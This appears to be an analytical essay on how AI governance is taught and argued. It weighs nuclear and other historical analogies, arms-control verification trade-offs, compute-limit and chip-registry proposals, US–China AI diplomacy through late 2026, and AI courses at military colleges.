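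George Ball, a senior official at the State Department, objected that Vietnam differed from Korea in important ways. North Korea had sent an army openly across a border, the United Nations had authorised the defence, and South Korea had a fairly stable government. In South Vietnam, many of the fighters were local insurgents and one government after another had fallen. Ball thought France's defeat in Vietnam in 1954 was a better guide. Khong found that the leaders had chosen their analogies because of superficial similarities and held on to them after hearing about the differences. He argues that they were not using Korea only to persuade the public of a decision they had already made, because they made the same comparisons in private, where they had less need to persuade anyone.

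Richard Neustadt and Ernest May offered a practical remedy in *Thinking in Time* (1986), which Zwetsloot also lists. Before discussing what to do, decision-makers sort statements about the present into known, unclear and presumed, then write down how the present resembles the past case and how it differs. In one of their examples, the swine flu scare of 1976, officials thought of the 1918 pandemic after a soldier died, and vaccinated more than 40 million Americans against an epidemic that never came. Sorting the statements would have shown that officials knew of only one death at one army base and were presuming a repeat of 1918.

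The lists below do not rank similarities and differences by importance, which depends on the question being asked. A single difference can outweigh ten similarities. Whether AI resembles nuclear technology has no useful answer, but a narrower question does, such as whether the few countries that make the key physical input can stop a dangerous capability from spreading. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, and most of the entries below reflect points from that review.

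| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Likeness: a scarce physical input | Enriched uranium or plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Likeness: civilian and military uses | Reactors and bombs share materials and skills | The same model can serve both |
| Difference: making another one | Each bomb needs more material | Copying a model costs almost nothing |
| Difference: finding the input | Radioactivity helps inspectors | Chips give off no such signal |
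| Difference: who develops it | Governments controlled it early | Private companies lead |
| Difference: how much input is needed | Physics sets a fairly stable minimum | Better methods keep reducing it |
| Unknown: how dangerous it is | Clear after August 1945 | Experts disagree |
| Unknown: whether the leading powers will want to limit it | The superpowers eventually did | Unclear |

The most important rows for this question are those about copying and the amount of input. Chip controls might limit who can train the most capable models, much as controls on uranium and plutonium limit who can build bombs. They would not stop a finished model from spreading, and developing a given ability would take fewer chips each year. The nuclear record is encouraging only about limiting who can train models. President Kennedy feared in the 1960s that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the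 1970s. According to Vermeer, only ten have ever acquired them, although dozens could have. But each of those countries had to obtain its own material, which a country with a copied AI model would not have to do.

Many of the works that Hatz reviewed point out that Hiroshima produced a consensus about nuclear danger and that nothing similar has happened with AI. If so, governments might cooperate on AI only after a disaster. RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory* calls it too simple to say that the shock of 1945 convinced leaders to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The dates support this, since the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested bombs by the end of 1964, and the non-proliferation treaty came only in 1968. A disaster involving AI could just as easily persuade governments that they need more AI.

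Hatz argues that the nuclear comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, shows which policies would fail for AI, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. The second reason is the strongest, because we learn something by finding out why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI. But the review included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations on AI, so most were presumably written by people who already thought the comparison worthwhile. Making radical ideas respectable can also do harm. The Manhattan Project has helped make proposals for an American race to superintelligence respectable, as well as proposals for international control.

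Rebecca Crootof makes a more sceptical argument about autonomous weapons in a 2018 article that Zwetsloot lists. According to Loss's summary in *Annotated Bibliography for Workshop* (2018), people tend to think of these systems either as more independent versions of existing weapons or as robot soldiers, and both comparisons misrepresent legally important features. The law can concentrate on the person holding a rifle because the rifle does not choose whom to shoot. Soldiers do choose, but a court can punish them, and it cannot meaningfully punish a machine. Both comparisons also encourage people to imagine a single object, although an autonomous system might consist of software spread across many sensors and launchers. Crootof concludes that analogy fails for autonomous weapons and that states need additional law.

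The argument is strong against using one analogy to settle a legal question, but weaker as a reason to give up analogies, since Crootof's own case depends on identifying where each comparison fails. Commanders also need some rule while states negotiate, which can take decades. Treating the system as a weapon at least keeps responsibility on the people who decide to use it.

### Using several precedents together

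Two of Stanford's readings compare several historical precedents, which can protect against relying on a misleading analogy. Vermeer compares nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and matches each to a possible kind of AI. International controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on physical equipment. If AI poses little risk, governments could leave most decisions to engineers and companies, as the United States did with the internet. AI that is dangerous but easy to obtain might need shared professional norms like those in genetic engineering.

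Vermeer treats encryption mainly as a warning. Until the 1970s hardly anyone outside government needed it. When academics invented methods that businesses could use, the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Determined foreigners obtained it anyway, and there is some evidence that American software companies lost sales. Encryption deliberately weakened for export left security flaws that researchers were still finding in 2023. By the end of the 1990s the government had dismantled most of the restrictions. The June 2026 order against Anthropic also applied export law to software, but unlike a published encryption method, this was software the company could still withdraw from its users.

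It is hard to know in time which kind of AI one is dealing with, which makes Vermeer's scheme difficult to apply. Vermeer mentions the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easiest to change while it is new and its effects are hard to see, and hardest to change once they are clear. A model can also move from one category to another, for example if it is very expensive to train but becomes available to everyone when its developer publishes it.

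Aidinoff and Kaiser use nuclear secrecy, recombinant DNA and the polygraph (lie detector) as precedents. They argue that American secrecy after 1945 did not prevent a Soviet bomb but made it easier to silence critics, because scientists accused of disloyalty often could not see the evidence against them. The polygraph is the most unusual of their cases because it never worked reliably. Judges largely kept it out of court from the 1920s onwards, but by 1983 private employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year. Aidinoff and Kaiser see the same pattern in facial recognition, which police forces and schools adopted despite high error rates for some groups.

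They conclude from these cases that experts cannot regulate themselves, that oversight has to include people outside the research community, and that reviews must continue as a technology changes. These conclusions fit Cambridge in 1976 well but are harder to apply to military AI, where a public hearing could reveal to an enemy how a system works. All three cases are mainly American, and the essay barely discusses what a country should do if its rival does not hold such hearings.

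### Precedents that courses rarely assign

Industrial accidents get little attention in the sampled courses' sessions on precedents, though Stanford's lecture on nuclear power may touch on them. *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Montgomery, 2023), a course at Reed College, assigned readings on the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima, along with Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Perrow argued that in complex systems with tightly linked parts, small faults will sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw, however careful the operators are. Students who learn only about bombs and terrorists may assume that every disaster is deliberate.

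Courses also rarely cover successful agreements outside the military field. AI Safety Fundamentals' *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, from a course on AI safety, includes environmental agreements as well as nuclear arms control. The best-known environmental success is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which countries agreed to phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It helped that a few companies made most of the chemicals and could sell substitutes, but a powerful AI model has no obvious substitute. Still, leaving out such cases could make cooperation between rivals look rarer than it is.

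Failed plans for cooperation also deserve more time. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz's review, the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Marginal Revolution's *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons* (2023) quotes a study by Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe, who found that such radical schemes can win broad support in a crisis, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical". None of the three courses in the table devotes a session to the plan. Students who study only signed treaties may underestimate how much depends on whether a rival sees the terms as fair.

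The "missile gap" is a useful case for any class on arms races. In the late 1950s many American leaders believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built up its own. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had only a handful. The United States had also raced to build an atomic bomb before Germany, whose programme was much weaker than it had believed. These cases do not prove that the United States is overestimating China in AI, where China's published models show that it is a real competitor.

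Courses also tend to tell nuclear history from Washington's side. Zwetsloot's guide lists an article on whether the United States should have attacked China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Chinese readers may find it more relevant to chips that China built a bomb after losing Soviet help. In June 1959 the Soviet Union broke its promise to help China build one, and it withdrew its experts the following year. China named its first bomb "596" after June 1959 and tested it in October 1964.

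## How far can arms control serve as a model for AI treaties?

Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin's *Strategy and Arms Control*, which Zwetsloot recommends, describes arms control as an "enlargement on the scope of military strategy". Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009) calls the passage containing this phrase the most widely used definition. It is broader than what many people take arms control to mean, which is getting rid of weapons. Enemies may still share an interest in avoiding a war that neither wants, spending less on preparing for one, and limiting the destruction if it comes.

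On this view, arms control includes setting up a telephone line between two capitals, and also buying submarines that an enemy cannot find, if doing so leaves both sides less tempted to strike first. *The Future of Arms Control*, an article from 1961, adds that arms control may not reduce the number of weapons.

How arms control is defined affects how much anyone can expect from diplomacy on AI. States would find it very hard to agree on a binding limit on what AI systems can do. But Schelling and Halperin would also have counted as arms control an emergency channel for AI accidents, or matching promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons.

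Governments can want the same treaty for different reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguished three aims: disarmament, stability and advantage over a rival. He argued that successful agreements have served several of these aims at once, because their supporters seldom agree on what arms control is for. An AI treaty might likewise need support from both Americans who want to keep a lead and people who want everybody to slow down.

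Zwetsloot wrote in 2018 that few people had yet thought about arms control and AI together. The guide's readings that combine the two cover autonomous weapons and AI's effect on nuclear arms control. None is mainly about limiting the training of powerful models, which is now the basis of several treaty proposals.

### Four agreements and their results

| Agreement | What it limits | How members check | What happened |
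|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Only five members may have nuclear weapons | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear sites | Few countries built a bomb, but North Korea left the treaty and did so |
| US–Soviet missile agreements, 1972 | Missile defences, and launchers for long-range missiles | Each side's satellites | Launcher numbers levelled off, but warheads multiplied |
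| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Bans the weapons completely | No inspectorate | The Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | Bans the weapons and requires members to destroy their stocks | An international body inspects military and industrial sites | Members had destroyed all declared stocks by 2023, but Syria used chemical weapons after joining |

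The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows nuclear power but bans most members from making nuclear weapons, so inspectors have to look inside the power stations. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) quotes a senior US official as saying in 1967 that spies could often find a nuclear plant but could rarely tell what went on inside. IAEA inspectors measure nuclear material, seal containers and install cameras. They missed Iraq's secret programme before the 1991 Gulf War because they were visiting the sites Iraq had declared, and the agency later sought wider access.

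Governments accepted these visits partly because inspectors could learn little about an army from a nuclear power station. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal nuclear technology, but they raised no concerns about secrets outside the nuclear programme. They also thought inspections could show the Soviets that West Germany was not building a bomb, and so give them less reason to attack.

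The 1972 US-Soviet missile agreements, which needed no inspectors, succeeded where a similar American proposal had failed in 1964. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes the later success to better satellites, which could by then count missile silos reliably. But the agreement on offensive missiles counted launchers, not warheads, so both countries fitted several warheads to each missile. If an AI treaty counted chips or computing operations, developers would likewise have reason to look for ways to get more capability from each operation.

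The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen without inspections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The government blamed bad meat, and Russia admitted to the weapons programme only in 1992. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes disputes over commercial secrets, defensive research and export controls, which were harder to settle because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon.

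Chemical plants also have civilian uses and valuable secrets, yet governments agreed to inspect them. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a company cover sensitive equipment during some inspections if it satisfies the inspectors another way. Inspectors can also set their analysers to report only the chemicals that matter to the convention. This is an encouraging precedent for AI because it lets inspectors answer a narrow question without learning everything about a factory. But the chemical and biological treaties differed in timing as well as inspections. Negotiators finished the chemical convention after the Cold War, when the largest owners of chemical weapons had less use for them.

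### The end of New START

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. Signed in 2010, it allowed each country up to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads and 18 inspections of the other a year.

The treaty had been failing for years. Inspections stopped in 2020 during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its information sharing in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine. *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three other agreements that states had already abandoned, covering medium-range missiles, conventional forces in Europe and observation flights.

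Inspectors worked under New START for most of a decade, and the treaty broke down because relations between the United States and Russia did, so its history is not evidence that inspection cannot work. An AI treaty between the United States and China would face the same risk, perhaps over Taiwan. China also has little experience of such limits, since New START and the 1972 agreements did not cover it. Vaynman and Volpe thought in 2023 that China seemed unwilling to consider nuclear arms control until it caught up with the United States.

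### How inspections can undermine a deal

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman ask why arms control is rare when arms races cost everybody so much. A state could remove the fear that it will cheat by letting inspectors go wherever they like, but Coe and Vaynman argue that states refuse because inspectors would also learn things that are useful in a war. An agreement must therefore reveal enough to catch cheating without exposing an honest state to attack.

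Suppose states A and B agree to ban a weapon that B could build secretly. Keeping the deal is worth 10 to each of them, compared with no deal. If B cheats and A fails to notice, B gains 30 instead. If A notices, the deal collapses and B gains nothing. B will therefore comply only if the chance of detection is at least two thirds.

A's satellites alone give a 20 per cent chance of detection. Inspections raise that chance, but the inspectors also see B's air defences and learn how well its troops are equipped. Without that information, A would lose 10 by attacking. The table compares a case where each extra 10 percentage points of detection adds 2 to the value of an attack with one where it adds 5.

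| Chance of detecting cheating | B's expected gain from cheating | A's gain from attacking, if inspections reveal little | A's gain from attacking, if inspections reveal a lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (satellites only) | 24 | −10 | −10 |
| 60% | 12 | −2 | 10 |
| 70% | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| 90% | 3 | 4 | 25 |

The deal holds only if neither side can gain more than 10 by breaking it. If inspections reveal little, a 70 per cent chance of detection is enough to stop B from cheating without giving A a reason to attack. If they reveal a lot, no level of inspection works. B would cheat at a 60 per cent chance of detection, and A would attack at 70 per cent.

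These numbers are invented, and the published model is more complicated. In it, the two states bargain repeatedly, B can expel the inspectors before it starts to arm, and A can respond by building weapons instead of attacking. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that similar results hold when both sides can arm.

The example suggests two ways to save a deal. Satellites good enough to give a 70 per cent chance of detection would make inspectors unnecessary, which is roughly what happened in 1972. Or negotiators could design inspections that reveal less, as they did for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The United States first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that it could not let Soviet inspectors into its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty let inspectors monitor a missile factory with a sensor that recognised banned missiles without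 revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

Between the world wars, Britain, the United States and other naval powers limited their battleships because spies could easily see a battleship under construction. They failed to agree on limits for aircraft, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because its stocks of war material were dangerously low. One minister worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard", which might have led France to doubt Britain's promise to defend it.

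Iraq in the 1990s is their most striking case. The United States wanted proof that Saddam Hussein had given up chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but it was also trying to overthrow him. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but inspectors who searched them could learn how to reach him. The office that concealed Iraq's weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had infiltrated inspection teams, so he had reason to suspect the inspectors, but American officials took his obstruction as evidence that he still had the weapons.

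Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off. Inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, entered presidential palaces and found no active weapons programme, and the United States invaded anyway. The case is better evidence of why Saddam resisted inspections than of what would have satisfied the United States.

Their theory also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however powerful the banned weapon, because both sides could monitor each other perfectly and save the cost of an arms race. But this assumes that arming is a waste of money, which is often untrue of AI. A country that agreed to stop training models would give up commercial and civilian benefits, so the savings might be too small to sustain a deal.

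### Can inspectors tell military AI from civilian AI?

Vaynman and Volpe apply the same trade-off to technology. Almost every technology has some civilian use, so they consider "dual use" too broad a label to explain why some agreements succeed. They propose two variables instead. The first is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses, which depends on a technology's physical features, how people make and deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. The second is how deeply the technology is built into the armed forces and the wider economy, because inspectors might come across more secrets when a technology is used in more places.

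| | Limited range of uses | Built into many activities |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Long-range missiles: best prospects | Warships and aircraft: agreements with few or restricted inspections |
| Hard to tell apart | Nuclear technology: intrusive but tolerable inspections | Cyber weapons and many drones: the "dead zone" |

They checked the idea against 24 technologies and found that states had reached agreements on almost none of those in the dead zone. The pattern is informative, but the researchers already knew which treaties existed when they rated the technologies, so hindsight may have influenced some ratings.

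They place AI in the dead zone as well. An inspector would have to look inside a military AI system to learn its purpose, and a government would fear that the inspection would expose other weapons or commercial products. They therefore expect attempts to limit military AI to face "insurmountable challenges".

This placement is convincing for finished models, because a bank and an air force could run the same program. Training is different because it takes large data centres, and a treaty could limit every large training run, whatever its purpose. Inspectors would then have to measure the size of a run but not judge whether it was military. That would move AI closer to warships, which are easy to recognise but awkward to inspect. The disadvantage is that the limit would also apply to a hospital's model or a chatbot.

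Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating behaviour instead of capabilities when a technology falls in the dead zone. States might ban certain attacks without trying to count the software that could carry them out. They acknowledge that other states can then respond only after someone has broken the rule and done the damage.

### Limits on training runs

One of the strictest proposals came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival. In November 2025 its researchers published a draft agreement in which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That limit is well below the frontier, since training Llama 3 70B in 2024 took about six times as many operations.

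To check compliance, members would move any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s into declared sites, where inspectors could monitor their use. The threshold is low so that nobody can do much with the chips outside these sites. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, so 16 of them running at 40 per cent of full speed would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Intelligence agencies would look for hidden data centres, and whistleblowers could report violations.

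Better training methods could make this limit ineffective, as they could any compute threshold. The draft therefore bans research that would bring superintelligence closer or make the agreement harder to verify. The ban addresses the weakness in principle, but it would be harder to verify than the limit itself, because satellites can see a data centre's power supply but not a researcher working out a new training method on a whiteboard. It would also require governments to police scientific ideas. The researchers acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet.

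Daley, the chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, examines a milder bargain. The United States and China would have to declare any training run above an agreed size in advance and let the other side monitor it, but could make it as large as they liked. Laboratories and cloud companies would keep records that are hard to alter undetected. A jointly governed technical body would compare the records with chip inventories and ask for access if something looked wrong. A state that broke the rules might face tougher inspections or lose access to the other's market.

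If a short lead in AI could become permanent, the leading country might see no reason even to warn its rival, because it would give up some of its advantage by doing so. Daley accepts this and claims only that the bargain makes sense if neither country is sure a lead would last and both fear an expensive emergency response to a surprise. Whether the United States would accept the bargain therefore depends on whether its leaders think a lead of several months could be decisive.

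Inspectors would also have to detect violations of an AI treaty quickly. IAEA inspectors aim to detect missing weapons-usable material within about a month, but a training run may last only ten weeks, and thieves can copy the finished model in hours. Daley therefore wants checks during training, since finding a violation afterwards would be too late to stop it.

### Chip registries

A registry would list every advanced AI chip, its owner and its location. Both proposals need something like it, because monitoring declared data centres is of little use if nobody knows how many chips are elsewhere. The cheapest check is to pick serial numbers at random and ask to see the chips. If 1 per cent of a large stock is missing, a random sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including a missing chip (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). The sample does not need to be larger even if the country owns millions of chips.

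Sampling cannot find chips that never entered the registry, such as those already smuggled into China. Supporters can reply that very few factories make advanced chips, so a registry that recorded chips as they left the factory would become more complete each year as older chips wore out or became obsolete. That works only if China opens its own factories to the same checks. A government might also split a training run among many small sites, or among companies in several countries, which would make it harder to add up the computing power used.

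A registry could also reveal too much to an enemy. Even brief reports on chip use could show how quickly a country can assemble computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do secret work. Daley warns that better analysis increases this risk. An intelligence agency could combine the reports with satellite images, power use and job advertisements, and could keep the data until it had better AI to analyse them.

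To keep inspections from leaking secrets, Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the system separates evidence of compliance from other secrets and lets the inspected country check what the inspectors collected. Chemical inspectors already use analysers that do something similar. For AI, researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that filterability works against a hostile state.

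In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues propose combining verification methods so that a cheat would have to defeat several at once. They describe six largely independent approaches, from security features inside chips to separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. They acknowledge that engineers have yet to build or properly test many of the technologies.

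### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In 2023 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, welcomed the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA. His request in November 2026 was less specific. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), he urged governments to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight.

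An agency could keep accounts of chips and training runs, much as the IAEA does for uranium and plutonium. It could compare its own measurements with a country's declarations and visit sites to resolve differences.

The IAEA mainly inspects countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union checked limits on their own arsenals through separate agreements. An AI agency would have to inspect the two strongest countries, which is closer to what New START did than to the IAEA's usual work. An agency modeled more closely on the IAEA would leave those two free to continue while it inspected everybody else, and many governments would find that unfair.

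Supporters of a neutral inspectorate can argue that it would help the leading countries too. Coe and Vaynman think a third party could ease the trade-off they describe by inspecting everything and reporting only whether a state was complying. But both sides would have to trust it, and Saddam Hussein's experience with infiltrated inspection teams would make governments cautious. Daley writes that "trust the inspector" is not a security architecture. Combining automatic checks with a small neutral staff seems more realistic than an agency whose inspectors see everything.

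### How much verification is enough?

In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that neither number came from a scientist. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so each government had to decide how much doubt it would accept. The two governments failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

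American opponents of a complete ban also argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavern. This was possible but difficult, and opponents emphasised the assumptions that made it look easiest. Daley expects similar arguments about hidden training runs. Governments would limit inspections for fear of spying, which would leave more doubt, and opponents would use that doubt to demand inspections that no government could accept.

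Governments can escape this cycle, as they did with the 1987 missile treaty, when both sides lowered their demands after looking closely at what they needed to know. Daley proposes that scientists from rival countries test verification methods together before their governments take firm positions. Seismologists did this for the later ban on all nuclear tests, but the work took two decades. AI researchers would need much shorter rounds of testing.

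### Diplomacy up to December 2026

In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that this was not a formal agreement. The two governments negotiated when and how to announce the policy, but each had adopted it for its own reasons and neither made its restraint depend on the other's. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control is broad enough to include such parallel restraint. It may last without inspectors, since neither leader wants software to start a nuclear war.

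The 2026 talks covered more subjects than earlier ones but did not obviously produce stronger commitments. At the May summit in Beijing, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. He thought China was interested in talking because the United States was ahead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By the end of the month, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was describing only an agreement to keep discussing whether to set guardrails together (Mitchell, 2026, *Hegseth*). In September the two presidents agreed to create a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

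They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in the same interview he also described the agreement as covering "major" military actions. A rule for every military decision would apply to a drone choosing a truck as its target, while a rule for major actions might apply only to starting a war or launching a large attack. The narrower rule would be much easier to reconcile with US policy, which permits some weapons to select their own targets.

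Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*, but that phrase refers to AI in general and does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

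A written promise to require human approval of attacks would settle which actions it covers and give later governments and military planners a text to follow, but it would not guarantee compliance, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. Compliance would also be difficult to check, because a foreign observer cannot see whether an officer approved an attack or how carefully the officer considered it. Both countries have strong reasons of their own to keep the promise for nuclear launches, but less reason to keep it in a fast drone battle, where waiting for a person could mean losing.

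On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised to share warnings of serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Neither the United States nor China signed.

Guterres made his request for a global framework at a summit in Barbados two weeks later. The summit issued a call to action for governments and companies to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips. This resembles the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised countries without nuclear weapons help with civilian nuclear energy. Poorer countries may have little reason to accept limits on AI unless they also get some of its benefits.

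On 24 November Guterres told the UN Security Council that people alone must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. He again urged governments to begin negotiating a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In 2023 he had asked them to finish one by 2026.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put the Shenzhen understanding in writing and define what counts as a "major" military action.

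## How does the teaching differ in military colleges and outside the United States?

War colleges teach officers both to use AI and to think about how it affects world politics. A problem for instructors outside the United States is that many of the best-known texts on AI and power come from the United States, one of the two leading competitors in AI.

### American military colleges

Professional military education is the schooling of officers at staff colleges, war colleges and defence universities. American officers typically attend an intermediate course as majors (lieutenant commanders in the navy), after about ten years of service. A smaller number return for a senior course as lieutenant colonels or colonels. Each course lasts about ten months and consists mostly of a fixed core in strategy, planning and national security.

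AI is most visible in the electives. The U.S. Naval War College's *Resident Naval War College Elective Program* for 2026–27 lists about 70 options, three of which have AI or large language models in the title. One combines AI with cyber security, and the other two are new. *Large Language Models for Warfighters* uses projects, demonstrations and guest talks to give officers working knowledge rather than technical depth. In *Writing with AI*, officers use the tools to test their ideas about authorship and authority, then draft an AI writing policy for an institution. An officer could graduate without taking any of the three, although the core courses may also cover AI.

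Another elective covers drone warfare and has no close equivalent in the civilian courses. Students propose ways to use unmanned systems at sea, test their proposals in a physics-based simulation and record the results for the navy, which is still deciding how to bring these systems into the fleet. Congress has questioned the analysis behind the navy's plans, so the coursework could have some influence on real decisions. The class is classified Secret, so outsiders can see only its description.

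The Naval Postgraduate School in California teaches the technology in more depth. According to the school, its new master's degree in AI includes deep learning, computer vision, robotics and the defence of machine-learning systems against attack. Its *Artificial Intelligence for Military Use Certificate* is for people who need less technical detail, and aims to teach them enough to make good decisions about buying and applying AI.

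| Institution | What it offers | Who it is for | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval War College | *Large Language Models for Warfighters* | Resident students, mostly mid-career officers | One trimester |
| Naval War College | Certificate in ethics and emerging military technology | A few selected students | Three trimesters, alongside the degree |
| Naval Postgraduate School | Certificate in AI for military use | Military professionals and civilians | Four courses over four quarters, by video |
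| Naval Postgraduate School | *Leading Data and AI-enabled Organizations* | Defence leaders | Short course |

The ethics certificate is the closest of the four to a civilian seminar. Students take an extra course and write an original research paper on what a technology such as AI, genetic manipulation or autonomous vehicles means for the military profession.

### Learning about AI by using it

Some colleges bring AI into exercises that officers already do. *AI Enters the Classroom at the Marine War College* (2025) describes pilot programmes in staff planning, wargaming and decision-making at the Marine Corps War College. The guiding idea is that AI should support leaders without replacing them.

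Instructors disagree about how much military colleges should use AI. In War on the Rocks in April 2025, James Lacey of Marine Corps University argued that the colleges should embrace AI instead of trying to preserve traditional methods. Lacey had spent the academic year experimenting with it. A reply in the same publication called for a middle way, because students who rely on AI too much may not develop the judgement the colleges are meant to teach.

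Both positions have a good argument. Officers' staffs will probably use AI, and officers are more likely to notice its typical mistakes if they have seen them in a classroom. But an officer who has never written a plan without help may be unable to tell when the software's plan is bad. A college could test this by giving officers from each kind of training a plan in which the software had made a serious error, and comparing how many noticed it.

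Official policy leaves open how much an officer needs to know about AI. The Defense Department's 2020 AI education strategy divided its workforce into six groups by what they do with AI, including leaders who set policy, engineers who build systems and the many people who use them. War college students mostly fall into the leader and user groups. Under that scheme, they need to know what AI can do, where it fails and who is responsible for it, but not how to write code.

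It is hard to find out whether they learn this. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the Department of Defense had not formally defined or identified its AI workforce. The department therefore can't easily check whether it has trained these people. The finding concerned staffing, not the quality of the war colleges.

Interest in AI is better documented. The U.S. Naval War College (2026) held AI workshops for incoming students on 30 July, where speakers included navy lawyers and staff from the Pentagon's AI office. A faculty conference followed the next day. Its organiser, Amanda Rosen, had planned a small gathering to share good practice, but 265 people registered, some from other military colleges. They discussed AI in course design, class preparation, security and wargaming, so for many of them AI was a teaching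 tool as much as a subject.

The college's president, Rear Admiral Darryl Walker, said on that occasion that AI could give commanders "crystal clear battlespace awareness" and help them move faster. Goldfarb and Lindsay, whose argument about prediction and judgement underlies one of MIT's readings, expected nearly the opposite. They thought enemies would corrupt the data and AI would add to the uncertainty. An MIT student might therefore start with doubts that new students at the Naval War College did not hear in their welcome. However, a short quotation in a press release is weak evidence about a curriculum, and the college also offers electives on deterrence, including escalation risks with Russia and China, and on technological innovation and international security.

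The contrast fits Rovner's suspicion that security scholars want to prevent war while strategists want to be ready to win it. A simpler explanation is that most students in an MIT undergraduate class will never hold a military command, while a naval commander may have to decide next year whether to trust a targeting system.

### Seven theories in Berlin

Outside the United States, the most detailed public account of how to connect AI with IR theory comes from Schopmans's seminar *The Global Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, taught at the Free University of Berlin in summer 2021. The first three weeks covered what AI is, its history and its dangers. Students then studied seven approaches to world politics, each with its own case.

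| Approach | What it examines | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | States seeking power and security | The United States, China and the "AI arms race" |
| Neoliberal institutionalism | How institutions help self-interested states to cooperate | The Global Partnership on AI |
| Liberalism | How politics at home affects what states want abroad | China's AI surveillance and its possible export |
| Constructivism | How ideas and norms change what states do | The campaign to ban autonomous weapons |
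| Feminist IR | How gender affects who has power and which problems count | The lack of diversity among people who build and govern AI |
| Postcolonial IR | How the legacy of empire affects politics and the study of it | Whether "global" AI ethics is really global |
| Marxist and neo-Gramscian IR | How class and corporate power sustain domination | Big technology companies and "surveillance capitalism" |

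US–China rivalry was therefore the main case in one of the seven weeks, although China came up again two weeks later. Schopmans also asked whether realism is a "self-fulfilling prophecy". A government that believes it is in a race may act in ways that start one. Rendall and colleagues fear that the United States could do this.

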